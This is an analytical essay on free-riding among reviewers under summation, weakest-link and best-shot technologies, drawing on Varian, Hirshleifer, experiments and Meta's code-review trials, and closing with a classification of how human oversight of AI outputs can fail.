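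Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, and for identical reviewers in a pure equilibrium the two do give the same level of detection. The group catches 90% of errors, but it would do best if one person read for 3.40 units and caught 96.7%. Contrary to Hirshleifer's expectation, best-shot doesn't widen the gap between what people provide and what is best for the group in this example, provided the reviewers settle on one person to do the reading.

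The three reviewers may well fail to settle on exactly one reader. If each decides independently whether to read, with a one-in-three chance of doing so, exactly one reads 44% of the time. Nobody reads 30% of the time, and at least two do the same work in the remaining 26%.

Under best-shot, each reviewer would rather that someone else read the report, whereas identical reviewers under weakest-link all prefer the same equilibrium and only need to trust each other to reach it. If one reviewer says she will read the report and the others believe her, she has good reason to keep her word, because otherwise nobody will read it. But a reviewer can also get someone else to read it by saying she is too busy, if the others believe her, so each has a reason to say so first.

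### Does the reviewer with the most at stake do the work?

Varian writes that under best-shot only one person will contribute, the one with the highest benefit-cost ratio. This is correct under summation, but a small example shows that it need not hold under best-shot.

Suppose a catch is worth 10 to reviewer A and 20 to reviewer B, and each unit of effort subtracts 1 from the payoff of the reviewer who makes it. Working alone, A would choose 2.30 units of effort and B would choose 3.00. If A reads for 2.30 units, she catches 90% of errors, and B gains 20 × 0.9 = 18 by idling. If B works, her best choice is 3.00 units, which catches 95% of errors and leaves her with 20 × 0.95 − 3.00, or about 16. B therefore idles. A expects no help, so she has no reason to change her effort either, and the two are in equilibrium.

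| Who reads | Errors caught | A's gain | B's gain | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, for 2.30 units | 90% | 6.7 | 18.0 | 24.7 |
| B alone, for 3.00 units | 95% | 9.5 | 16.0 | 25.5 |

Both rows are equilibria under best-shot, but only the second is under summation, because B can then build on A's work. Starting from A's 2.30 units, B could add 0.69 units and raise detection to 95%, for a benefit of 1, which exceeds the 0.69 she puts in. Under best-shot, she would need the full 3.00 units for the same improvement, since the first 2.30 would only repeat A's reading, and the extra 5 percentage points are not worth that much to her.

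Varian's conclusion is the only possible outcome only when the stakes differ greatly. If a catch is worth 10 to A, it must be worth more than about 49 to B for her to read even when A already has. If it is worth between 10 and 49 to B, either of them may end up doing the reading.

A better argument for expecting B to read is that she has more to lose if nobody does. Suppose that each of them chooses only between idling and her stand-alone effort, without knowing what the other will do. Idling is better for B only if she is at least 89% sure that A will read, whereas A needs to be only 74% sure that B will. If both are in doubt, B is more likely to read. But in a team where A has always done the checking, B may be sure enough of A to leave the report to her, and the team will then miss twice as many errors as it would if B took over.

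The equilibrium in which the person with the highest ratio of value to effort cost idles can also be the better one. The expert values a catch at 10 and has an effort cost of 1, while the slower colleague values it at 40 and has an effort cost of 2. Under summation, the colleague did all the work because her ratio was higher. Under best-shot, the expert may do it instead. The colleague then gains 36 by idling, compared with 32 by reading. Detection falls from 95% to 90%, but the pair's joint gain rises from 41.5 to 42.7 because the expert's reading costs much less. Varian summarises Hirshleifer as concluding that an efficient best-shot arrangement generally leaves the work to the people with the lowest costs.

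### Strong members who leave the work to others

Competition between teams can have the same effect. *Top guns may not fire* (Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta, 2013) studies groups that compete for a prize. Each group's performance is its best member's effort, and everyone in the winning group benefits. One example is rival research ventures, in which one member's high-quality innovation makes its partners' lesser innovations obsolete.

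They prove that at most one member of each group works, for the same reason as with reviewers. If two worked, the one who did less could stop without affecting the group's chances. There is always an equilibrium in which, in every active group, the member who values the prize most does the work. There may also be what they call perverse equilibria, in which that member idles and a colleague who values the prize less works.

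In the version they solve in detail, a group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, and each unit of effort lowers a member's payoff by 1. In an example with two groups, each has a strong member who values the prize at 20 and a weak member who values it at 10. In one equilibrium, only the strong members compete, and each puts in 5 units. In another, only the weak members compete, and each puts in 2.5. Each group wins half the time in both cases. In two other equilibria, the strong member of one group competes against the weak member of the other.

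For the strong member to stay idle when weaker members work in every active group, her value must not exceed her working colleague's value multiplied by

(1 + √p)²,

where p is the group's chance of winning. With two evenly matched groups, p is one half and the limit is about 2.9. If a strong member valued the prize at more than 2.9 times what it was worth to her colleague, she would step in.

Chowdhury and colleagues attribute these extra equilibria to the contest. Citing Varian and others, they accept the standard view that a best-shot public good without rival groups has only one equilibrium, in which the strongest member acts. But the example of A and B has two equilibria without a rival group. The argument depends only on the second person being unable to build on the first person's effort.

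Their explanation of why strong members join alliances also applies to reviewers. B would gain 16 as the only reviewer, and she gains the same 16 if she joins A and does all the reading, so she benefits from the partnership only if A does the work. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that a contest designer can rule out the perverse equilibria by choosing groups whose members value the prize unequally enough. For a review, this would mean putting one person who cares a great deal about the report with others who care little, because a panel whose members care almost equally leaves it open who will read.

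### Partial overlap and backup readers

Few pairs of reviewers have perfectly nested catches. If only half of the second reviewer's work repeats her colleague's, as in the earlier better-shot example, her work adds something, but she still has no reason to do it. If two reviewers each value a catch at 10 and one has read for 2.30 units, a little more effort by the other brings her a benefit worth only half that effort, so one of them does all the reviewing, as in the pure best-shot case.

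The more A's and B's catches overlap, the more B can care about the report and still leave it to A. If their catches are independent, B steps in as soon as her stake is higher than A's. If half of her work is independent, she steps in once her stake is more than twice A's, and if none of it is, once it is nearly five times A's. An organisation whose reviewers think alike can therefore count less on the most concerned one to make up for a colleague's shortcomings.

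Relying on one reader is risky if she might not do the reading. Suppose the three identical reviewers have agreed that one of them will read, but there is a 10% chance that other work prevents her from reading and nobody notices. Detection then falls from 90% to 81%. A second reviewer who knows of the risk would still not read as a backup, because her effort matters only one time in ten and a catch is worth only 10 to her. A catch is worth 30 to the three together, so for them a backup reading of 1.10 units would be worthwhile and would raise detection to about 88%.

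If the chance of a lapse were 20%, the second reviewer would choose to read for 0.69 units. Under weakest-link, the same doubt about a colleague would lead her to read less. So a manager who publicly vouches for the whole team's diligence may encourage effort when every reviewer has to do her part, but discourage it when one is enough.

### Experiments with best-shot goods

Harrison and Hirshleifer noted that people free-ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and thought one reason might be that many public goods don't follow the summation rule. In *An experimental evaluation of weakest link/best shot models of public goods*, they had people contribute under all three technologies. People contributed in turn in the sequential version, and at the same time, without seeing each other's choices, in the sealed-bid version.

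With sequential play, the results strongly confirmed the theory for summation, weakest-link and best-shot goods. With sealed bids, people made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. This difference makes sense for a best-shot good, because the order of play determines who contributes. The first person can contribute nothing and leave the second to choose between providing the whole good and going without. With sealed bids, each person has to guess what the other will do, and people who guess wrongly either duplicate each other's effort or provide nothing.

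The sequential best-shot game then became a test of whether people accept very unequal outcomes. Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002), in *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, describe how Prasnikar and Roth (1992) compared it with the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second person refuses, both get nothing. If both are selfish, the second should accept almost any offer, so the first should offer almost nothing. But the most common offer is half, and people often reject offers of less than 30%. The selfish prediction for the best-shot game is just as unequal, yet players commonly reach that outcome.

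Prasnikar and Roth explained the difference by how people respond to someone who is more generous than the theory predicts. A generous offer in the ultimatum game makes the other person more eager to accept, while a generous contribution to a best-shot good makes the other person less willing to contribute. If two reviewers each value a catch at 10, the second gains 6.7 by reading when the first does nothing, but only 0.4 when the first reads for 1 unit. When the first reads for 1.2 units, the second idles. A reviewer who starts generously therefore soon learns that she will get no help.

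Andreoni and colleagues tested this explanation with 126 students in three games that used the same payoff table. In each game, a Red player and a Blue player decided how many investment units to buy at 10 cents each. Red valued the good slightly more and would have bought 9 units alone, while Blue would have bought 8. In two of the games, both players' units were added together. The players chose at the same time in one, and Red chose first in the other. In the third, Red also chose first, but only the larger purchase counted. Each student played 14 rounds in the same role, with changing anonymous partners.

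If both players were selfish, Red was predicted to buy everything in the simultaneous game and earn 35 cents, while Blue earned $1.25. In both sequential games, Red moved first and was therefore predicted to buy nothing and earn $1.14, leaving Blue to buy 8 units and earn 35 cents. The table's last two columns cover the final five rounds.

| Game | Predicted purchases (Red, Blue) | Pairs at the prediction | Average shared level |
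|---|---|---|---|
| Summation, both choose at once | 9, 0 | 1% | 7.16 |
| Summation, Red first | 0, 8 | 17% | 6.55 |
| Best-shot, Red first | 0, 8 | 61% | 7.33 |

In the simultaneous game, Red and Blue players bought almost the same amount on average, although the theory predicted that one would buy everything. Red players valued the good more, yet in the best-shot game 10 of the 21 bought nothing in any of the last five rounds, and 16 averaged less than one unit. The experiment is therefore direct evidence that a person with a higher benefit-cost ratio may buy little or nothing under best-shot, at least when she moves first.

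Prasnikar and Roth's argument doesn't explain why the three games came out so differently. In all three, the person who should pay in theory has less reason to pay the more the other gives, so by that argument people should play selfishly in every game. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that people depart from an unequal equilibrium when they have an alternative that is both more equal and better for the disadvantaged person. Red can relieve Blue under summation by buying a few of the units, but a few units from Red don't help Blue under best-shot.

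The same is true of reviewers. Under summation, two reviewers who each value a catch at 10 can do 1.15 units of reading each, catch 90% of errors and gain 7.8 apiece. If their catches are nested, the same split catches only 68% of errors and they gain 5.7 apiece. Even the one who would otherwise have done all the reading is worse off, since she would have gained 6.7. Under best-shot, reviewers can share the work fairly only by taking turns across reports. Three reviewers who each read every third report in full gain 8.2 per report on average. The students couldn't take turns like this because they kept the same role and met the same partner at most twice.

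The average shared levels are also relevant to Hirshleifer's ranking. The efficient level was 17 units in all three games, but the students provided about 7. The best-shot groups provided slightly more than the others, despite having far more outright free-riders. This agrees with Varian's view that the shortfall can be much the same under best-shot and summation, although in this experiment the order of play had already determined who would contribute.

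The published payoffs also let us work out what would happen if Red and Blue chose at the same time. Under best-shot, each player's best response is to buy nothing if the other buys more than 2 units, and otherwise to buy her full stand-alone amount. As with A and B, there would be two pure equilibria, one where Red buys 9 units and Blue buys nothing, and one where Blue buys 8 and Red buys nothing. Andreoni and colleagues didn't run this version, so Harrison and Hirshleifer's sealed bids are the closer test of reviewers who can't see what their colleagues are doing.

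### Naming one reviewer at Meta

Programmers at Meta often send a code change to a whole team for review. They may not mind which member reviews it, or may not know who is best suited, because the company keeps its code in one shared repository and many changes affect parts that other teams own. Only one reviewer needs to accept a change for it to go forward. Getting the change reviewed is therefore a best-shot task, even if finding the errors in it is not, and each member of the team can hope that someone else will review it.

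*Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* describes this as a case of the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to act when others are present who could. Meta's randomized trial tried to counter this effect by naming one person, which cut the time in review by 11.6%. Time in review includes waiting and reading, but not the author's time spent on revisions. The time reviewers spent looking at each change didn't differ significantly, so most of the reduction probably came from shorter waits.

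Meta then adopted the practice for all changes that authors send only to a team. When the company announced this, one developer objected that naming people would take their time away from other reviews. In response, the researchers looked at changes that already had a named reviewer during the trial and found no significant difference in how long those took.

The result fits the theory that the difficulty under best-shot is deciding who does the work. It is also stronger evidence than the comparison at Mozilla, where requests to a group took about as long as requests to a named person, because authors at Mozilla had chosen which kind to send. However, the trial measured delay and did not count the errors that reviewers caught or missed. The time a reviewer spends with a change open on the screen is also a poor measure of how carefully she reads it.

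Meta's system picked the named person at random from the top three candidates in a ranking that predicts who will take part in a review. The two most important factors in the ranking were how long a candidate had spent looking at the author's earlier changes and how many reviews she had been assigned. Having written changes to the same files accounted for only 5% of the model's predictive power. The ranking is a sensible way to find someone who will respond, but that person isn't necessarily the one who can find errors with the least effort.

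In an earlier trial with 28,000 authors, Meta also tried to take workload into account by moving less busy people up its list of five suggested reviewers. The workload of the top suggestion fell by 18%, but authors picked that person for only 20% of changes instead of 30%, because they passed over people who had time but too little experience with the code. Time in review didn't change significantly.

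These authors could correct an unsuitable suggestion, whereas in the team trial the system chose the reviewer. A named reviewer may know the code less well than the colleague who would eventually have volunteered. If both would spend ten minutes on the change, the named reviewer will let more errors through, and neither the time in review nor the time spent reading will show the extra errors.

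## Rewards, liability and the order of review

Naming a reviewer, as Meta did, settles who should read a change but gives that person no new reason to read it well. An organisation can give reviewers a reason by charging for missed errors or setting a standard of care. It can also change who reads first and what later reviewers see. Each of these measures works under some technologies and fails or does harm under others.

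### Charging for missed errors

In the example with three reviewers, a catch is worth 30 to the group, but each reviewer counts only her own 10. Under summation they therefore stop at a total of 2.30 units of effort instead of 3.40. Varian's remedy is to fine one person, if the system fails, by the amount that the others lose. With two people, the first pays v₂ after a failure and can expect

v₁P(x₁ + x₂) − v₂[1 − P(x₁ + x₂)] − c₁x₁.

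More effort now makes her more likely to receive v₁ and less likely to pay v₂, so she stops when

(v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁.

This is also the condition for the best total effort for both. (Varian prints the penalty with a plus sign, which would reward her for a failure and put v₁ − v₂ in the second formula. The condition he derives is the right one, so the slip doesn't affect his result.)

In the example, a reviewer who faces a fine of 20 reads for 3.40 units and catches 96.7% of errors. But the example's values are averages over reports with and without an error. If 8.5% of reports contain one, the fine for an actual missed error would have to be about 235 units, or nearly 20 hours of her time at 5 minutes a unit. If half of all missed errors never come to light, the fine would have to be twice as large. Few employers could charge so much. Half the fine achieves more than half the improvement,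 because effort depends on the logarithm of the stakes. She then reads for 3.00 units and catches 95% of errors.

The fine should fall on the person with the lowest cost of effort. The expert values a catch at 10 and has an effort cost of 1 per unit, while her slower colleague values it at 40 and has an effort cost of 2. A fine of 40 leads the expert to read for 3.91 units, which is best for the pair, and she catches 98% of errors. If the organisation instead fines the colleague 10, the colleague reads for 3.22 units at a cost of 6.4 and catches 96%. Lawyers call the rule of holding the lowest-cost person liable the doctrine of the least-cost avoider. Varian cites the legal economist Steven Shavell's warning that it is correct only in rather special circumstances, of which summation is one. An organisation that doesn't know whose costs are lowest could fine everyone for the others' losses.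 Both reviewers would then have 50 at stake, and the one with the lower cost would do the reading.

Under *strict liability*, the payment goes to the colleagues who suffered the loss. A colleague who expects full compensation has no reason to read. This does no harm under summation, where she should leave the work to the expert anyway. However, Varian warns that people who are overcompensated may try to be injured. A reviewer who would gain from a missed error might keep quiet about one she had noticed.

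### A standard of care

Under the weakest-link technology, full compensation stops all three reviewers from reading. If one must compensate the other two, each of those two gets 10 whether or not the group catches the error, so neither reads. The smallest effort is then zero, so the liable reviewer has no reason to read either. Without strict liability, the three could have reached their best equilibrium.

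Varian therefore proposes a *negligence rule*. The organisation sets a standard of due care, and anyone who falls short of it pays for the others' losses if the system fails. Anyone who meets it pays nothing. The standard is the best common effort, x*, which for two people satisfies

(v₁ + v₂)P′(x*) = c₁ + c₂,

because both have to work to raise the minimum.

Suppose the second reviewer meets the standard. The first gains nothing by exceeding it, since her colleague's effort then sets the minimum. Below the standard, the marginal benefit of her effort is (v₁ + v₂)P′(x₁), including the liability she avoids. With diminishing returns, this is more than c₁ + c₂, and therefore more than c₁, so she keeps reading until she meets the standard.

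In the earlier example with unequal stakes of 20, 10 and 5, the third reviewer stopped at 1.61 units and the group caught 80% of errors. Under a standard of 2.46 units, her expected payoff is 2.1 if she meets it and −3.6 if she still stops at 1.61. She therefore meets it, and the group catches 91% of errors. But her expected payoff is 0.3 lower than it was without the rule, so she has reason to argue for a lower standard.

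The rule can remove the worst equilibrium, in which nobody reads, though Varian notes that many others remain. Suppose that each of three identical reviewers must pay 20 if she puts in less than 2.30 units and the error gets through. If nobody else reads, a reviewer who puts in 2.30 units catches nothing, but she avoids the fine. This makes reading worthwhile for her even if she doesn't trust her colleagues, so the worst equilibrium disappears.

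A standard of effort is harder to enforce than a fine, because the organisation has to know how hard each person worked and not only that an error got through. Enforcement is easier if the work leaves a trace, for example if reviewers must record the source they used to check each figure.

According to Varian, a negligence rule also works under summation, where the standard would be 3.40 units for one reviewer and nothing for the rest. The same assignment suits best-shot, but a fine alone is less reliable there. If a colleague has already read for 2.30 units, a reviewer facing a fine of 20 can expect a payoff of 7.0 if she doesn't read and only 5.6 if she reads for 3.40 units, because she would have to start from the beginning. Everyone therefore has to know in advance who will read.

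### Who should read first

Suppose now that reviewers work in turn and each sees how much effort the earlier ones made. Under summation, the second reviewer adds just enough effort to bring the total up to the level she would choose if she worked alone. The first reviewer can therefore leave all the work to the second or do it all herself, and anything in between only saves the second reviewer time.

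Suppose a catch is worth 10 to A and 20 to B. If they read at the same time, B reads for 3.00 units and they catch 95% of errors. If A goes first, she does nothing, B still reads for 3.00 units and detection stays at 95%. But if B goes first, she knows that A will read for 2.30 units if B does nothing. B is then better off doing nothing, as she was under best-shot when A was already reading, and detection falls to 90%.

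Varian concludes that under summation, having reviewers work in turn never makes the system more reliable and may make it less so. An organisation that still uses a sequence should put the less motivated reviewer first. In the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, the average shared level under summation was somewhat lower when the person with the higher stake went first than when both chose at the same time.

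Under the weakest-link technology, reviewing in sequence helps because it leaves only the best equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The first reviewer knows that her colleagues will match her effort, up to the level that the least motivated of them is willing to support. She chooses that level because less effort would limit what the group achieves and more would be wasted. Hirshleifer used this argument to justify treating the best equilibrium as the reasonable prediction.

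### Whether reviewers should see each other's effort

A sequence has these effects only if later reviewers can see what earlier ones did. Winter (2010), in *Transparency and incentives among peers*, found that when efforts are complements, an employer can motivate a team more cheaply if its members see more of each other's effort.

An example in Winter's earlier working paper, *Co-location and Incentives* (2006), shows why. Two workers each have a task, and the project succeeds only if both tasks do. A task always succeeds if the worker makes an effort, which costs c, and otherwise succeeds with probability α. The employer sees only whether the project succeeds. If neither worker sees the other's effort, each needs a bonus of at least c/(1 − α) to make effort worthwhile. If the second worker sees the first's effort and shirks whenever the first does, the first worker lowers the chance of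 success from 1 to α² by shirking, instead of to α. A bonus of c/(1 − α²) is then enough for the first worker, while the second's bonus is unchanged. With an effort cost of 1 and α at one half, the total bonus falls from 4 to 3.33.

The same mechanism can keep divided reviews from failing. In the earlier example, each reviewer checks one part of a report, each part contains an error, and the report is worth 10 to each reviewer only if all the parts end up free of errors. The table compares the best equilibrium when the reviewers all read at once with the outcome when they read in turn and see how long earlier reviewers read, but not whether they found anything.

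| Reviewers and parts | Clean reports, all at once | Clean reports, in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 3 | 65% | 70% |
| 4 | 44% | 60% |
| 5 | 0% | 50% |

With five reviewers, the first reads for 2.30 units because her colleagues would do less if she did less, and might give up altogether. Later reviewers have fewer colleagues to influence, and the last reads for 1.79 units.

When efforts are substitutes, a worker who sees a colleague shirk does better to work harder, so being seen does not deter the colleague from shirking. Winter shows that the bonuses needed are then the same however much workers see of each other's effort, provided they respond sensibly to what they see. Bag and Pepito (2016) find a stronger effect in a two-period model where one person's effort can fully replace another's. If each extra unit of effort brings less benefit and is more burdensome than the last,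 seeing each other's interim efforts makes everyone work less.

A manager who can put only a few people together should therefore choose people whose efforts are complements. In Winter's example of teams making turkey sandwiches, a bread cutter, a mayonnaise spreader and a turkey slicer who work on the same sandwiches should share a room, rather than three bread cutters. If each report needs one person to check its figures and another to check its references, the two people working on the same report should see each other's progress.

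Winter proves that a chain, in which each reviewer sees only the one before, works as well as full information, in which each sees everyone before them. If the second reviewer works only when the first did, the third can infer the first's effort from the second's. *See No Evil* (Steiger and Zultan, 2011) tested this experimentally by showing people no earlier decisions, only the previous one, or all of them. When each contribution made the next more valuable, the chain produced as much cooperation as full information. The benefit of seeing others' decisions appeared only after several rounds.

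Steiger and Zultan also tested a case in which contributions added up and a selfish person would always give nothing. Overall contributions did not differ significantly between the conditions. People early in the sequence gave more when others would see their choice, but people late in the sequence gave less under full information because they were more likely to see that somebody had given nothing. Steiger and Zultan mention a journal editor deciding whether to show reviewers the earlier reports. Their results favour showing each reviewer only the latest report, although a report reveals less about effort than the choices in the experiment did.

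### When a second reviewer should do little

A second reviewer who approves a report after thirty seconds may be doing what is best for the group, even though she looks like a free-rider.

Lijo's model of checking makes the difference clear. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error, finding one takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and missing it costs 600 minutes later. A catch then saves 590 minutes. Under the exponential detection law, another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as the chance that the draft still contains an undiscovered error is above 5/590, or 0.85%. The best checking time is

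5 × ln(10% / 0.85%) = 12.3 minutes.

The first reviewer should therefore read for 12.3 minutes, which catches 91.5% of errors. If she finds nothing and passes the draft to an equally skilled colleague, the chance that it contains an error is 0.93%. This is slightly above 0.85% because it excludes the drafts in which she found an error. The colleague should read for 5 × ln(0.93% / 0.85%), or about half a minute.

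The second reviewer does little because the first has already done nearly all the worthwhile checking. She isn't free-riding, since in this calculation she bears the full 600 minutes. A penalty that made her read for another 12 minutes would waste more time than it saved.

Free-riding would instead show up as less total checking time. If a lone reviewer bore only 200 of the 600 minutes, she would check for 6.7 minutes and miss about a quarter of the errors. An organisation should therefore compare the total checking time with what the stakes justify, since comparing the reviewers' efforts with each other is a poor test for free-riding.

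A second reading is worth most when the quality of the first is in doubt or when the two reviewers notice different things. If there is a 20% chance that the first reviewer approved the draft without reading it, the chance of an error in an apparently clean draft is 2.9%, and the second should read for about 6 minutes instead of half a minute. If the second reviewer alone can recognise a certain kind of error, and 5% of drafts contain one, she should spend about 9 minutes looking for it, however carefully the first has read.

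### Paying for early work that others revise

Rewards are harder to design when later reviewers change the work. If a final report is correct, the person who wrote the first version may have been careful, or somebody else may have corrected her mistakes. In a preliminary draft, *Washed Out by the Crowd?*, Ye (2026) compares paying the first writer if the final report is correct with paying her if it agrees with her version.

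In the model, a report is a choice between two answers. Review leaves a correct first report correct with probability S (for preservation) and corrects a mistaken one with probability R (for repair). Suppose careful work by the first analyst raises the accuracy of first reports from 55% to 65%, so that out of 100 reports, 10 that would have been wrong are right. Each of these 10 ends up correct with probability S instead of R, so careful work adds 10(S − R) correct final reports. A correct first report matches the final one with probability S, while a mistaken one matches only if it isn't repaired, which has probability 1 − R. Careful work therefore adds 10(S + R − 1) matches between first and final reports.

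If both numbers are positive and R is at least one half, agreement responds at least as strongly to effort. The necessary bonus is the cost of effort divided by this response, so agreement is then the cheaper basis for pay.

Ye's numerical example uses these accuracies and a chain of reviewers, each of whom sees only the previous report and some evidence of her own. The last two columns give the effect, in percentage points, of the analyst's effort.

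| Later reviewers | Mistakes repaired | Effect on final correctness | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 5.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 45% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 53% | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 69% | 0.7 | 4.5 |

If careful work costs the analyst 1, then with ten reviewers she needs a bonus of about 150 for final correctness, but only 22 for agreement. With one reviewer she needs about 18 for correctness and 55 for agreement. If reviewers copy the first report, agreement is certain and a bonus for it gives no incentive. It is best to base the bonus on whether the first report was correct, which captures the full 10 points, but an organisation may not have kept that report or may never learn the truth.

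Ye takes the reviewers' effort as given, which matters here because the second reviewer whose efficient reading time is half a minute repairs only about 9% of the errors that reach her. Rewarding the first reviewer for agreement would then mostly reward her for her colleague's short reading time.

The main model also assumes that the two answers are equally likely, but most work sent for review has no serious error. If 10% of items contain an error and later reviewers catch 90% of those, a first reviewer who approves everything unread still agrees with the final verdict 91% of the time. Ye extends the model to unequal odds and finds that an unpopular report that survives review may be stronger evidence of effort than a popular one. For error detection, this suggests paying for flags that later reviewers uphold rather than for agreement in general. An organisation can estimate S and R from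 a sample of cases where it eventually learns the truth.

### An extra reviewer for risky changes

Meta has tested a remedy that combines several of these ideas. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale* (Paraspatki, Reznicek et al., 2026) reports a five-week randomized trial on 15,794 code changes. These were the riskiest 5%, as scored by a language model that Meta had trained to predict which changes would cause incidents. Half went through ordinary review. For the other half, the system named an additional reviewer, and authors saw a warning if they tried to release a change without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer, though they could override it by giving a reason.

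The share of changes whose final version fell below the high-risk threshold rose by 9.56% relative to ordinary review. Authors abandoned 13.09% more changes, and reviewers wrote 6.18% more comments. The time from submission to release rose by only 0.45%.

It is hard to say how much of this the extra reviewer achieved, because the treatment combined a risk warning, a named person and an obstacle to release. Code authors could also clear the warning by adding a plan for undoing the change safely. The main outcome is a weak measure because it comes from the same model that flagged the changes. An author may have removed a real danger or merely rewritten the code in a way that the model scored as safer. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't measure whether fewer incidents followed. The abandoned changes may include good work as well as bad.

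Although the system named an extra reviewer, the total time that reviewers spent on each change rose by less than 1%. Varian's summation model predicts something like this, because an additional reviewer with the same stakes replaces other people's effort rather than adding to it. But many of the named reviewers may not have responded. The number of people commenting rose by only 5.63%, and engineers complained that the system often picked people who didn't know the code well enough.

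Paraspatki and colleagues then built a better recommender and compared it with the old one in a two-week trial on 5,372 changes, keeping the rest of the procedure the same. The reviewers it recommended commented 9.94% more and accepted 7.77% more changes, and total reading time rose by 10.79%. The share of changes that ended below the risk threshold did not change significantly, though this trial was smaller and shorter than the first and may have missed a modest effect. Still, the lack of a detectable improvement despite the reviewers' extra work makes it more plausible that the warning and the obstacle to release produced much of the original gain. To test this, Meta would have to randomize the warning and the extra reviewer separately and count the errors that got through.

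## Which structure human oversight of AI outputs has

When people oversee an AI system, the technology depends on who sees each output and who can stop it. Three engineers who all read the same AI-written code change, and can each block it, face a different problem from three who divide a queue of a thousand changes among themselves.

No published work seems to classify AI oversight by Hirshleifer's technologies. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), an interdisciplinary framework, defines effective oversight as oversight that "reduces occurrence and severity of harms", regardless of how overseers' efforts combine. The classification below is therefore an analysis based on the earlier models, and nobody has tested it as a whole. An agent, in the fourth row, is an AI system that takes actions such as editing files or sending messages.

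| Arrangement | Technology | What the answer depends on | Predicted failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several people check one output, and any of them can block it | Summation or best-shot | How much their catches overlap | Reviewers leave the reading to each other |
| Reviewers divide one output by part or expertise | Close to weakest-link | Whether one error spoils the whole output, and whether reviewers can cover for each other | The least careful reader limits the result, and doubts about her discourage the others |
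| Reviewers share out a stream of outputs | Close to weakest-link across outputs | Whether a single bad output does all the harm | One lapse is enough, and a lapse becomes more likely as the stream grows |
| Any one person can approve an agent's action | Close to weakest-link | Whether a refusal is final | The quickest or most lenient approver decides |
| Many users report faults after release | Summation or best-shot | Whether one report leads to a correction in time | Users leave the reporting to others, or reports pile up unread |

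### Whether people miss the same AI errors

If an output needs every reviewer's approval, any reviewer who finds an error can stop it. For example, the EU AI Act generally requires two people to confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. The structure of the task then depends on whether people miss the same AI errors. It is summation if reviewers miss errors independently, and best-shot if the best reviewer catches every error the others catch.

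The closest data come from a simulation by Biro and colleagues (2025). PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* says that 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors, and could edit each reply before sending it. According to epocrates, the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of them did not adequately address the errors. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

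These figures allow a rough test for nesting. If the range of 13 to 15 applies to each of the four errors, as it appears to, between five and seven physicians caught each one. If detection were nested, with the more careful physicians catching everything the others caught, at least five would have caught all four errors. Only one did, so different physicians must have caught different errors. At least one of two randomly chosen physicians would have caught a given error 45% to 59% of the time, compared with 25% to 35% for one physician. That is about the rate expected if physicians missed errors independently, and it favours summation over best-shot. However, the evidence comes from only four planted errors in one simulation, so it is weak support for a general conclusion.

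Experts also seem to notice different things when they assess research. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), experts who appraised papers on microbes and cancer generally named different, complementary limitations.

Some AI errors may escape almost every reviewer. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But it adds that omissions may be particularly hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

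*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that an AI system had probably invented. Conferences like these normally send each paper to several reviewers. Perhaps none of them could recognize a false reference by reading it, or perhaps each could have looked the references up but didn't think it was their job. In either case, another reviewer who reads the same way would add little, but one reviewer assigned to look up every reference could find most of the false ones.

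Reviewers who take the same shortcuts can also miss the same errors. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents, 12 of them at one large company. The developers set limits before an agent started, planned the task with it and reviewed its code afterwards, but they rarely watched it work. One reported reading every line. Others took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, judged the work by the agent's plan, skimmed the code, or trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know.

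Suppose two reviewers both approve any change that passes its tests, and the tests expose 70% of errors. Together the reviewers catch 70%, so the second adds nothing. If the second instead reads the code and catches 70% of errors independently of the tests, together they catch 91%. An organisation can therefore move a review from best-shot towards summation by giving reviewers different methods.

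An organisation could measure the overlap between reviewers by planting errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) did this for AI reviewers, using 100 errors in psychology papers.

### Dividing one output or a whole stream

Reviewers who divide an output by page can still read each other's pages, but those who divide it by expertise often can't check each other's work. If a lawyer and a statistician review an AI-drafted expert report for a court, the lawyer can't catch the statistical errors that the statistician misses by skimming. Division by expertise is therefore closer to a weakest-link technology, provided that one error is enough to spoil the report.

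Dividing review by stage leaves more room to correct a lapse. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need*, Zhu, Wang and Zhang (2026) had AI systems carry out social science studies from start to finish. In one version, people had to approve the research question, the strategy for identifying causes and the decision to publish. Critical failures occurred in 16% of those studies, compared with 72% when the AI system ran without these checks. Someone who approved a hopeless research question could still refuse publication later, so one lapse didn't necessarily ruin the study. But the experiment provides little evidence about reviewers' effort, because Zhu and colleagues didn't measure how long people spent on each check, and the version with human checks also used fixed code for the data work instead of code the AI system wrote as it went.

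When reviewers divide a stream of outputs among themselves, each output may have only one reader. Suppose ten reviewers split 1,000 AI outputs at random, ten outputs contain a dangerous error, and each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching any error she reads. They will catch all ten errors only 35% of the time. If one reviewer approves everything unread, that falls to 12%. Even if the other nine then caught every error in their shares, the chance of catching all ten would only return to 35%.

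This is a weakest-link problem only if one bad output does all the harm, such as when a flawed code change exposes a customer database. If ten wrong replies to customers each do a little harm, the idle reviewer lets about one more of them through, and her colleagues' work still prevents as much harm as before.

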